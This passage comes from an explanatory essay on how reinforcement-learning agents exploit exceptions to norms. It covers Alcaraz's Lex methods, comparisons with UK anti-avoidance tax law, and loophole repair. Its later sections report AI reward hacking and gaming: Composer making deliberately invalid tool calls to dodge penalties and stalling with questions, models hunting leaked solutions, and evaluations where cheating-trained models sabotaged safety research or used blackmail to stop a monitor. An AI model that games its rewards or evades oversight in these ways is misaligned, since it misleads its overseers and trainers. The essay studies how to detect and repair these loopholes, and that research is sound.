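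Lex-C deals with this by adding two criteria. The first favours actions that reach more goals, and the second favours, among those, actions that comply with the norm even though an exception applies. The car now takes the detour if there is one, and uses the pavement only if it cannot reach its destination otherwise.

Lex-O also excuses an agent that caused an exception while pursuing another goal. At each step, it works as follows:

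1. For each objective, find the actions that are best for achieving it and also minimise violations.
2. Keep the actions for which $Q_{C\dagger}$ is 0 under every norm, meaning that the agent can go on without misusing an exception it caused.
3. If the agent takes one of these actions, remember this for the rest of the run.

The signal $C_\ddagger$ equals $C_\dagger$ until the agent has earned this excuse, and is 0 from then on. For example, if the designer has listed leaving energy in the local pool for neighbours as a goal, a building that does so may afterwards buy from the national grid.

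Both Lex-C and Lex-O require the designer to label the states that achieve a goal. Alcaraz suggests that algorithms for discovering subgoals might eventually supply these labels. Both methods also learn more Q-functions than Lex. With three norms and two objectives, Lex learns 13, Lex-C 15 and Lex-O 18, counting those needed only to compute the new signals.

### Six small tests

Alcaraz compared the methods in six environments, each with a handful of states and no chance events. The environments vary in whether the agent or something external defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether pursuing a second goal defeats the norm as a side effect. These three factors give eight combinations, but Alcaraz dropped the two in which the norm is already defeated and pursuing a second goal would defeat it again.

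The baseline is the policy with the highest reward, which takes no account of norms.

| Case | Situation | Desired behaviour | Baseline | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An obstacle blocks the road and there is no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | An obstacle blocks the road and there is a longer detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
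| 3 | A building may buy from the grid only if it is short of local energy | take enough energy and do not buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | As in case 3, but sharing local energy is a second goal | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | A tram may speed only if it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | As in case 5, but serving a busy stop is a second goal | wait, then keep to the limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

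The baseline succeeds in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. When a method rated two paths equally, Alcaraz scored it on the worse one, so none of these successes depends on a lucky tie-break.

In case 4, Lex and Lex-C share the energy but then refuse to buy. Alcaraz thinks the building should achieve both goals, but recommends Lex-C to designers who disagree. In case 6, the tram can make up the delay by shortening its next stop. Lex-O would excuse it for speeding, since it waited in order to serve the busy stop. But $Q_C$ still ranks above reward, so the tram catches up the compliant way, by shortening its next stop.

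These results measure agreement with Alcaraz's own definition. The cases came from the same factors as the definition, and he alone decided which behaviour was correct, including whether the building in case 4 had a good excuse.

The baseline is also weak. An agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward would have been a better one, because norm avoidance appeared in that kind of agent. Judging from the descriptions, it would still fail cases 2, 3 and 5, where the most rewarding path without a violation goes through an exception. The new signals therefore seem to add something that a violation count does not.

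### A tram that can arrive late

The tram in case 5 cannot wait and then keep to the limit. Adding this option to the worked example changes the result for all three methods. Suppose a tram that does this arrives late, misses its goal, and earns 8 points.

At the stop, $Q_{C\dagger}$ for waiting is now 0, because the tram could still comply afterwards. But $Q_R$ for waiting is still 14 and $Q_G$ is still 1, because they are calculated for a different future, in which the tram speeds.

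| Method | At the stop | After waiting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex | waits, for the 14 points | keeps to the limit and arrives late | 8 |
| Lex-C | waits, for the 14 points | keeps to the limit and arrives late | 8 |
| Lex-O | waits, and earns the excuse | speeds | 14 |

Lex and Lex-C wait for a reward but then will not take the actions needed to collect it, so they end up with less than the 10 points for leaving on time. Lex-O does worse from the designer's point of view. Waiting counts as one of the best actions for arriving on time because the tram can speed afterwards, and it passes the compliance check because the tram could also keep to the limit. No single path both arrives on time and keeps to the limit, but the formulas do not require one. The agent therefore always has an excuse for the manoeuvre that the method was meant to prevent.

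This is a calculation from the published formulas, and Alcaraz did not test this environment, but it fits a known weakness of the approach. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note that the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the recursive equation that defines the best Q-values, does not apply to them. Such methods can also fail to reach the goal, they add. In the tram example, updating every Q-function with the action the agent would actually take next would remove the mismatch.

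### Side effects and unused exceptions

Slavkovik and colleagues treat a justified exception as a kind of disobedience, which they define as intentionally violating a norm. Responsibility in Alcaraz's sense depends only on a comparison of Q-values, not on intention, so an agent can be responsible for a harmless side effect.

A taxi drives through the town centre because there are more customers there. It picks up an injured person, which is an emergency that would permit speeding. People are injured more often in the centre than on the ring road, so another route would have made the exception less likely. The taxi is therefore responsible for the exception, and under Lex or Lex-C it keeps to the speed limit even with the patient on board. Under Lex-O it may speed, but only if the designer listed a suitable goal, such as finding a customer, and the central route was the best way to achieve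 it.

Responsibility is not penalised by itself; the taxi is penalised only if it later relies on the exception. $Q_D$ appears in none of the three rankings, so the agent has no general reason to avoid situations in which an exception applies. This is an advantage over the preference rankings that treated being served asparagus as a fault.

Exceptions that the agent did not cause raise a different problem. Suppose an ambulance on an emergency call can reach the hospital by speeding or by keeping to the limit. Both achieve the goal "patient at hospital", so Lex-C and Lex-O choose the compliant drive, because they consider time saved only after compliance. Alcaraz's definition gives the same answer, because it allows no excuse when a compliant path to the goal exists. The designer can avoid this by changing the goal to "patient at hospital within ten minutes", but must then make a similar change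 for every exception meant as a genuine permission. Lex handles the ambulance correctly, but fails in case 2 for the same reason.

Alcaraz acknowledges that some exceptions remove an obligation altogether, while others leave a norm that an agent should still follow where possible. He doubts that an agent can tell the two kinds apart by computation without more expert knowledge.

Using the worst value along a path also leaves a loophole. Suppose roadworks near the end of the line will make the tram late every day, whatever it does. Then $Q_D$ is −1 for every action from the first stop onwards, so no action is better than any other. The tram can wait at the first stop until it is late, hours before the roadworks would have delayed it, and speed for the rest of the day without counting as responsible. Using a sum instead would detect this, because waiting adds hours during which the rule is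 defeated, but it would also count the car as responsible for taking a longer route past an obstacle.

### When chance decides

All six environments are deterministic, but chance can change the result of the responsibility test. Suppose a signal fault makes the tram late with a probability of 2 per cent per minute, and the tram can choose between a five-minute route and a ten-minute route. The chance of a fault is about 10 per cent on the short route and 18 per cent on the long one, so $Q_D$ is about −0.10 and −0.18 respectively. If the tram takes the long route and a fault occurs, it counts as responsible for the delay. The worst-value update was meant to prevent the tram from being counted as responsible just because it took a longer route, but it does so only if the defeat is certain.

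The test also sets no minimum for the difference in $Q_D$, so a difference of 0.001 makes the agent fully responsible, even if it arises only because the estimate has not yet converged. The signal $C_\dagger$ has the same flaw, because it is −1 whenever $Q_C$ is below zero. A responsible agent with a 1 per cent risk of later non-compliance therefore receives the same signal as one that is certain not to comply.

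Alcaraz notes that the correct path may differ when outcomes are uncertain, and suggests thresholded selection. This could move an agent that would otherwise stay in its corner, like Pac-Man, but it does not change the responsibility test. The designer would need to add a second margin to that test, so that an agent is responsible only if another action would have reduced the chance of defeat by at least, say, 10 percentage points. This would excuse the tram on the long route, but it would also excuse an agent that raised its chances of an emergency by 9 points every time.

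### Several agents

The two trams that delay each other at junctions both pass the responsibility test, because each agent compares only its own actions. Blocking tram B doesn't affect tram A's schedule, so A's $Q_D$ is the same whether or not it blocks B.

The test can detect a bargain if one agent reacts to the other. If tram B blocks tram A only on days when A has blocked B, A's choice raises its own chance of being late. Q-learning can learn this pattern, and A becomes responsible. If the two trams block each other unconditionally, for instance because a shared operator trained them together, there is no such pattern to detect.

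One agent can also trigger an exception just so that another can use it. For example, a company's delivery robot might block a road so that the company's van can drive on the pavement. Neither machine then both creates the exception and uses it.

When several agents cause an exception, it is hard to assign responsibility even if they aren't cooperating. Suppose buildings may buy from the national grid once the local pool is empty, and two buildings each take enough to empty it by itself. If either held back, the other would still empty the pool. Neither could have made the exception less likely to apply, so neither is responsible, and both may buy.

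A judge could test joint actions instead and hold a group responsible if any combination of its members' actions would have prevented the defeat. This test covers the trams, the robot and van, and the two buildings. But the judge would also blame a tram that another tram had simply obstructed, unless there were a way to divide the responsibility. Alcaraz does not claim that his method avoids these failures.

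### How tax law deals with contrived exceptions

Alcaraz suggests that other definitions of responsibility may suit legal settings better. Tax authorities have long dealt with people who arrange their affairs to fit a favourable rule, and some countries have responded with a general anti-avoidance rule. The United Kingdom's version, the general anti-abuse rule in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*, applies in two stages.

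An arrangement is a "tax arrangement" if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was its main purpose, or one of its main purposes. It is also "abusive" if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". The Act lists circumstances to consider, including:

- whether the results are consistent with the principles and policy behind the tax rules;
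- whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps;
- whether it is intended to exploit shortcomings in the rules.

The tax authority may then cancel the advantage by making "just and reasonable" adjustments.

HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) treats the purpose test as objective, so nobody has to establish what the taxpayer had in mind. (HMRC's *Tax avoidance* page lists a newer edition from July 2021.) A tax advantage is usually the main purpose if the arrangement would not have happened without it. It can be one of the main purposes if someone has reshaped an ordinary transaction to change its tax result significantly. Even moving a company's accounting date can count.

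Many ordinary decisions meet this broad definition, and the abuse test then protects most of them. A hairdresser may take tax into account when choosing between working as a sole trader and setting up a company. By contrast, HMRC describes a company that wants to "sell" its losses to an unconnected company with taxable profits. The companies use complex transactions to get around specific rules meant to stop this.

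Doubtful cases go in the taxpayer's favour. HMRC has to prove the abuse and obtain the opinion of an independent panel, and an arrangement is not abusive if someone could reasonably regard it as a reasonable thing to do. If a straightforward transaction would be taxed on more than the real economic gain, HMRC also generally accepts contrived steps to avoid that charge.

### Cause and purpose compared

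HMRC's objective approach is useful for software agents because it doesn't require knowing their intentions. To decide whether there is an advantage, HMRC compares what the taxpayer did with what they would most likely have done otherwise. A designer can estimate what a learning agent would have done otherwise by training it again with the exception switched off.

In the tram example with the late option, if the exception is switched off, the tram earns 10 points for leaving on time and 8 for waiting and keeping to the speed limit. It would leave on time, so it waited only because it could speed afterwards. If the extra passengers were worth more, so that waiting and keeping to the limit earned 12 points, the tram would have waited even without the exception. The wait would then be excusable under a purpose test, but the tram would still be responsible for its delay under a causal test.

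The table applies both tests to cases from this section. The causal column follows from Alcaraz's formula, and the purpose column is a judgement about how a rule like the British one would apply to agents.

| Situation | Causal test: responsible? | Purpose test: avoidance? |
|---|---|---|
| A tram waits only because it may then speed | yes | yes |
| A tram would have waited anyway, and then speeds | yes | no |
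| A taxi on a shift that runs into the evening delays a trip until it may speed | no | yes |
| Two trams delay each other by agreement | no | yes |
| A taxi looking for customers comes across an injured person | yes | no |

The purpose test covers the evening taxi because the test compares the delayed trip with an earlier one. The causal test does not, since evening arrives whatever the taxi does. The purpose test also covers the trams because, under the law, the arrangement as a whole matters more than who took which step. The arrangement includes any agreement or understanding, whether or not it is legally enforceable.

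There is also a legal remedy for a weakness of Lex-O, which is that an agent can earn its excuse by combining the defeat of a norm with even a minor labelled goal. Under the British rule, HMRC may examine part of a wider arrangement separately, so that taxpayers cannot hide a tax scheme inside a commercial transaction. It must still consider the wider arrangement when deciding whether that part is abusive. A designer could likewise check whether the building in case 4 shared energy for its neighbours' sake or left them a token amount so that it could buy.

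The causal test better covers habits that serve several purposes. A tram that would have waited anyway still speeds more often than one that leaves on time, and pedestrians face the same danger whatever the reason for the delay. The causal test is also easy to apply at every step of training, whereas a test of reasonableness requires someone to decide what counts as a reasonable course of action. An agent that learns over millions of steps could find arrangements that are just reasonable enough to pass.

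The two approaches also differ in what happens after a finding of avoidance. An adjustment under the Act puts the taxpayer roughly where the most likely alternative would have left them, even if another alternative would have meant more tax. The same adjustment would reduce the tram's 14 points to 10. If the judge noticed only 80 per cent of staged delays, waiting would still earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 points on average, more than the 10 for leaving on time. Parliament added specific penalties for arrangements entered into from 15 September 2016. Adding a penalty of more than 1 point per detected delay to the tram's adjustment would make leaving on time the better choice.

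## Finding and repairing loopholes

It is hard to predict which exceptions an agent will exploit. For example, a designer can penalise staged delays only after noticing that trams stage them. Designers therefore usually repair rules in a cycle. They notice an exploit, work out which missing condition would have excluded it, add that condition, retrain the agent and check for further exploits.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes repairing a loophole in the training of Composer, its programming model. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples brought neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to exploit this exception by making an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor closed the loophole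 by counting invalid calls as failures.

At one point, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because making no edit did not reduce its reward. This loophole is harder to repair, because a penalty for every question would also discourage the useful ones.

### Reading the record of arguments

Suppose an agent on the smart grid receives the rewards 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. The numbers don't show what is alternating. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput points out that a judge built on arguments can also record which arguments were active at each step. The table shows two records that would fit these rewards, with Chaput's example on the left and a hypothetical alternative on the right.

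| Reward | Hoarding agent | Agent facing changing prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "stored too much energy" | "paid too much" |
| 0.8 | "gave a lot of energy" | "good comfort" |
| 0.2 | "stored too much energy" | "paid too much" |
| 0.8 | "gave a lot of energy" | "good comfort" |

The record on the left suggests adding the argument that cancels praise for hoarded gifts, while the one on the right may call for no repair. After retraining, the designer can check the record again. If the agent still alternates between storing and giving, but now takes a few ordinary steps in between, it has learned to wait until the new rule no longer applies.

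The record contains only arguments that someone has written. If no judge has an argument about storage, the low rewards appear with no explanation. Each of AJAR's judges has its own graph, so the designer may have to compare several judges' records to see the pattern.

During norm avoidance the violation signal stays at 0, so the rewards do not alternate. The designer can instead detect the avoidance by counting how often each exception applies. If medical emergencies excuse speeding on 1 per cent of a taxi's trips at the start of training and 20 per cent at the end, and the city has not become more dangerous, the taxi is probably seeking out emergencies.

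*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict exploits before training language models whose only reward comes from another language model acting as judge. For each known flaw in the judge, the researchers measure how often the judge wrongly accepts responses that could exploit it, and how often the model produces such responses before training.

The number of undeserved rewards depends on how often the agent gives a particular kind of wrong answer and how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of wrong answers in Latin, but only one response in 10,000 is a wrong answer in Latin. It accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers that end with the word "verified", and one response in 50 is of this kind. In 10,000 responses, the agent receives about one undeserved reward for wrong answers in Latin and about 40 for wrong answers ending with "verified". Training will probably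 reinforce ending answers with "verified" first, although the judge is much worse at detecting errors in Latin.

### Stating the missing condition

A new condition has to exclude the exploit without excluding the behaviour the designer wants. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) applies this requirement to programming tasks, where a program earns reward by passing a set of checks. An exploit here is altered code that passes the checks but behaves differently from the reference solution. A new check counts as a repair only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it. The researchers ask a language model whether each new check blocks the exploit, then run the check on the exploit to verify its answer.

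Unusually high scores can show where such repairs are needed. The researchers identified 28 tasks that the model Sonnet 5.5 could exploit. Across 134 public submissions, the success rate on these tasks was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same difficulty.

Norm designers can apply the same two-sided test to logged behaviour, but someone still has to think of the condition. Alcaraz tries to automate this step with ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), an algorithm that learns an argument graph from examples. Each example lists the facts of a situation and whether the agent took a certain action. Every possible fact, such as "the vehicle is a taxi", becomes an argument. ARIA adds a target argument, which stands for the action, and an argument $\lambda$, which can attack only the target. ARIA predicts that the agent will act if the target is in the grounded extension,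 so a fact that attacks $\lambda$ counts in favour of the action.

The search begins with the target alone and changes one attack at a time. It looks for the graph with the lowest score:

$$
h = \text{wrong predictions} + \frac{\text{number of attacks}}{|Args|^2}
$$

where $|Args|$ is the number of possible arguments. The fraction is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors always wins, and the number of attacks only breaks ties.

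Ten hypothetical records each describe a vehicle on a road. Two cars, two vans and two lorries drive on, while three taxis stop. None of these nine vehicles has a car park nearby. A fourth taxi has a car park nearby and drives on.

| Attack added | Prediction | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | every vehicle stops | 7 |
| $\lambda$ attacks the target | no vehicle stops | 3 |
| "taxi" attacks $\lambda$ | taxis stop | 1 |
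| "car park nearby" attacks "taxi" | taxis stop unless there is a car park nearby | 0 |

ARIA has now found an exception and the condition that defeats it. However, a graph in which "car park nearby" attacks the target directly would have the same number of attacks and also make no errors. The two graphs give different results once the designer adds an exemption for ambulances. If the car park attacks only "taxi", an ambulance may still stop beside it, but if the car park attacks the target, nobody may. Records without an ambulance near a car park cannot show whether the condition should apply only to taxis or to everyone.

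Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not produce a readable graph. Both trained on 70 per cent of each dataset and predicted the rest. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Support vector machine | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% |
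| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA's average accuracy is 91.5 per cent and the baseline's is 89.5 per cent, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. Without them, the baseline averages 95.9 per cent and ARIA 93.9 per cent. So ARIA loses little accuracy by using a graph that people can read and edit. None of these datasets concerns exceptions to norms, though. The closest test used 200 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4 per cent of the choices in that test data.

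### Would learned exceptions copy existing loopholes?

ARIA learns what people do, which may differ from what the norm allows. Suppose vehicles may stop on the road to unload goods, and drivers start keeping a "loading" sign in the window so they can stop whenever they like. Of 100 vehicles with the sign, 60 stop, most with nothing to unload. If the records include the sign but not the goods, an exception for vehicles with a sign corrects 60 wrong predictions and creates 40, so ARIA adds it. If only 30 of the 100 stopped, the exception would create more errors than it corrected, and ARIA would leave it out. ARIA therefore tends to copy a loophole once most of the people who could use it do so.

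In a review of other methods for learning norms, Alcaraz notes that some cannot distinguish personal norms from those of the whole society, which may make them unsuitable for learning from humans.

A designer could instead label each record by whether a traffic officer fined the driver. The graph would then describe what officers excuse. It would leave out any loophole they recognise, but would still include the loading sign if officers fall for it. Learned exceptions therefore need the same review as handwritten ones, which a readable graph at least makes possible.

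### Revising norms while the system runs

Designers can also let a program adjust the norms while the system runs. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) distinguishes relaxing a set of norms from strengthening it. Relaxing the norms makes some violations permissible and forbids nothing new, and strengthening them does the reverse. Adding an exception therefore relaxes the norms, and adding a condition that defeats an exception strengthens them.

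In one example, cars are fined €10,000 for exceeding 15 km/h on a road 10 km long. The system's goal is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes there. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so a car that obeys the norm defeats the goal. The program could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply the limit only in heavy traffic, or lift it after the first half of the road. It could also cut the fine to €5 and let the cars speed. The lower fine would not affect an agent that puts avoiding violations ahead of reward.

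If a 50 km/h limit is meant to keep a neighbourhood quiet but cars often break it, the program can strengthen the norm. It might extend the limit to the surrounding streets or raise the fine.

Dell'Anna and colleagues offer definitions and scenarios but no experiment. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) tests a related method in simulated traffic. The cars have to reach their destinations quickly without colliding, and they start with no norms. A program detects situations in which cars get in each other's way, models each as a game between the cars involved, and creates norms that the cars then adopt. The researchers report that once all the cars follow the resulting norms, they have no incentive to switch to any alternative set. They also tested whether the program adapts the norms to how much weight the cars give to avoiding collisions.

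This experiment creates norms from scratch and does not tighten or relax existing ones. Its stability result covers only switching to other norms, so a car could still follow the norms while defeating their purpose. Revising norms can also create new loopholes. If the program relaxes the speed limit whenever trips take too long, cars that learn from reward could drive slowly for a while to get the limit raised. Alcaraz cites a later proof by Dell'Anna and others that minimal norm revision is NP-complete, so no known method finds the smallest repair quickly in every case.

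### Does repair ever finish?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy* that patching one bad behaviour at a time will often fail. If an agent's best option is $X$ and the designer penalises $X$, the next-best option may be $X'$, a very similar act that the penalty doesn't cover. His example is an AI that has to make people happy. If its designers forbid it to give them heroin, it will probably find another chemical or trick with much the same effect.

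The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for whatever satisfies its criterion, so blocking one option does not remove the reason for choosing it. The environment must contain too many similar options for the designer to list, and the designer must be unable to say exactly what counts as a good result. Yudkowsky therefore recommends approving a cautious set of strategies rather than allowing everything except a list of bad ones.

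These conditions also show when repair can succeed. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so a designer who bans the centre can check that no other square works the same way. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition. The hoarding rule can succeed or fail, because an agent can wait out a rule about recent hoarding but not one that counts the hoarded energy.

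Tax shelters are a human example. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes how US tax authorities disallowed a shelter known as BOSS and changed their audits to detect it. A variant known as "Son of BOSS" then appeared, which the new audits missed.

They simulated this contest by evolving a population of transaction sequences against a population of audit score sheets. The sequences do well if they reduce tax without attracting an audit, and the score sheets do well if they flag such sequences. A score sheet gives points to suspicious kinds of transaction, and the points must add up to 1 because auditors have limited resources.

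One tax scheme that researchers have studied involves a Mr Jones, who owns most of a hotel through two partnerships. The hotel is worth $200, and his share of a sale would be $198. His share of its cost for tax purposes is $119, so he would have a taxable gain of $79. To avoid this, a trust he controls first buys the stake in the partnership that owns the hotel, using a $198 promissory note that is never meant to be paid. A tax election then raises the recorded cost to $198, which eliminates the taxable gain.

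Each of three experiments consisted of 100 runs of 100 generations:

- When the score sheets had no entry for this scheme, it appeared in 34 per cent of runs. Once it appeared, it spread and remained.
- When the score sheets covered all four suspicious patterns, the schemes stayed at their lowest level of success.
- When every score sheet had to give zero points to one pattern, the two populations chased each other indefinitely. New schemes spread quickly, and the audits caught up more slowly.

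The simulation supports both sides of the argument. Repair succeeded when the audits covered every way of creating a large artificial loss, which was possible because the simulated economy had only five parties and a few kinds of asset. A single permanent gap kept the contest going. Hemberg and colleagues imposed that gap to produce oscillations, so the result does not show that real audits must have one, but an auditor who lacks the resources to check everything is in a similar position.

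### Exploits that return in language-model training

Training a language model offers far more options than the simulated tax system. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports simulations of societies that keep patching the loopholes a model exploits. In five environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. In environments about drug patents and credit cards, the model changed its exploits to comply with the wording of each patch but kept the same method. The researchers attribute this to patches that addressed how an exploit looked but not its mechanism.

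*Which Loopholes Get Found?* includes a more controlled test. In four runs, the researchers simulated a patch by blocking one of the judge's flaws. Before training, they recorded which flaw they expected to dominate, and they were right in three of the four runs. The judge's error rates alone predicted none of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a designer may be able to identify the nearest unblocked exploit in advance and repair it in the same round.

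Some evidence also supports the more hopeful view. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to find leaked solutions to programming tasks in places such as a project's version history, copies of source code and software caches. In one early run, it did this in 12.33 per cent of all attempts at one set of tasks, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

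The grader in the same project also under-penalised invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The researchers added stricter checks, allowed shorter attempts, and ended any attempt with a malformed call at zero reward. Training then remained stable for the next 100 steps. Stable training does not prove that no exploits remain, however, because a model that has settled on one can also earn a steady reward.

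### Permitting the exploit

Some developers take the opposite approach, called inoculation prompting, and tell the model during training that it may use the exploit. This permission suspends the norm against cheating.

Telling a model in its prompt that cheating is acceptable is meant to contain the side effects of reward hacking. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that with such a prompt, the models still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

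Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. They then checked, among other things, whether it would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models trained without the permission became more misaligned as they learned to cheat. Those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues also ran a replication, but found no measurable benefit from the permission in the models they tested.

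The permission also seems to work only when it is in the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to build it into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find vulnerabilities. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But it learned to cheat sooner and ended up more misaligned than models that had neither the documents nor the permission. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

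According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the prompt has this effect because the model learns to associate the bad behaviour with an unusual instruction that it will not see in normal use. Results in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fit this explanation. Two small models whose training prompts included a sentence about a loophole used it nearly 100 per cent of the time. Once the researchers removed that sentence, the models almost stopped using the loophole.

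The model has still learned the exploit, and text that resembles the training prompt may bring it back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a finding that statements similar in form to an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. It also cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training with any fixed prompt, regardless of what the prompt permits. In another study it cites, by Wong and colleagues, inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Anthropic nevertheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

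Inoculation also leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model continues to practise cheating when it could be learning the task. Jose and Stastny trained other models on the same problems with all the vulnerabilities patched. These models also had low misalignment scores, and they did not learn to cheat. So if a designer knows about an exploit and can remove it, repair is the better option. A general permission can also cover exploits that nobody has found yet, but the model will still earn reward for using them.
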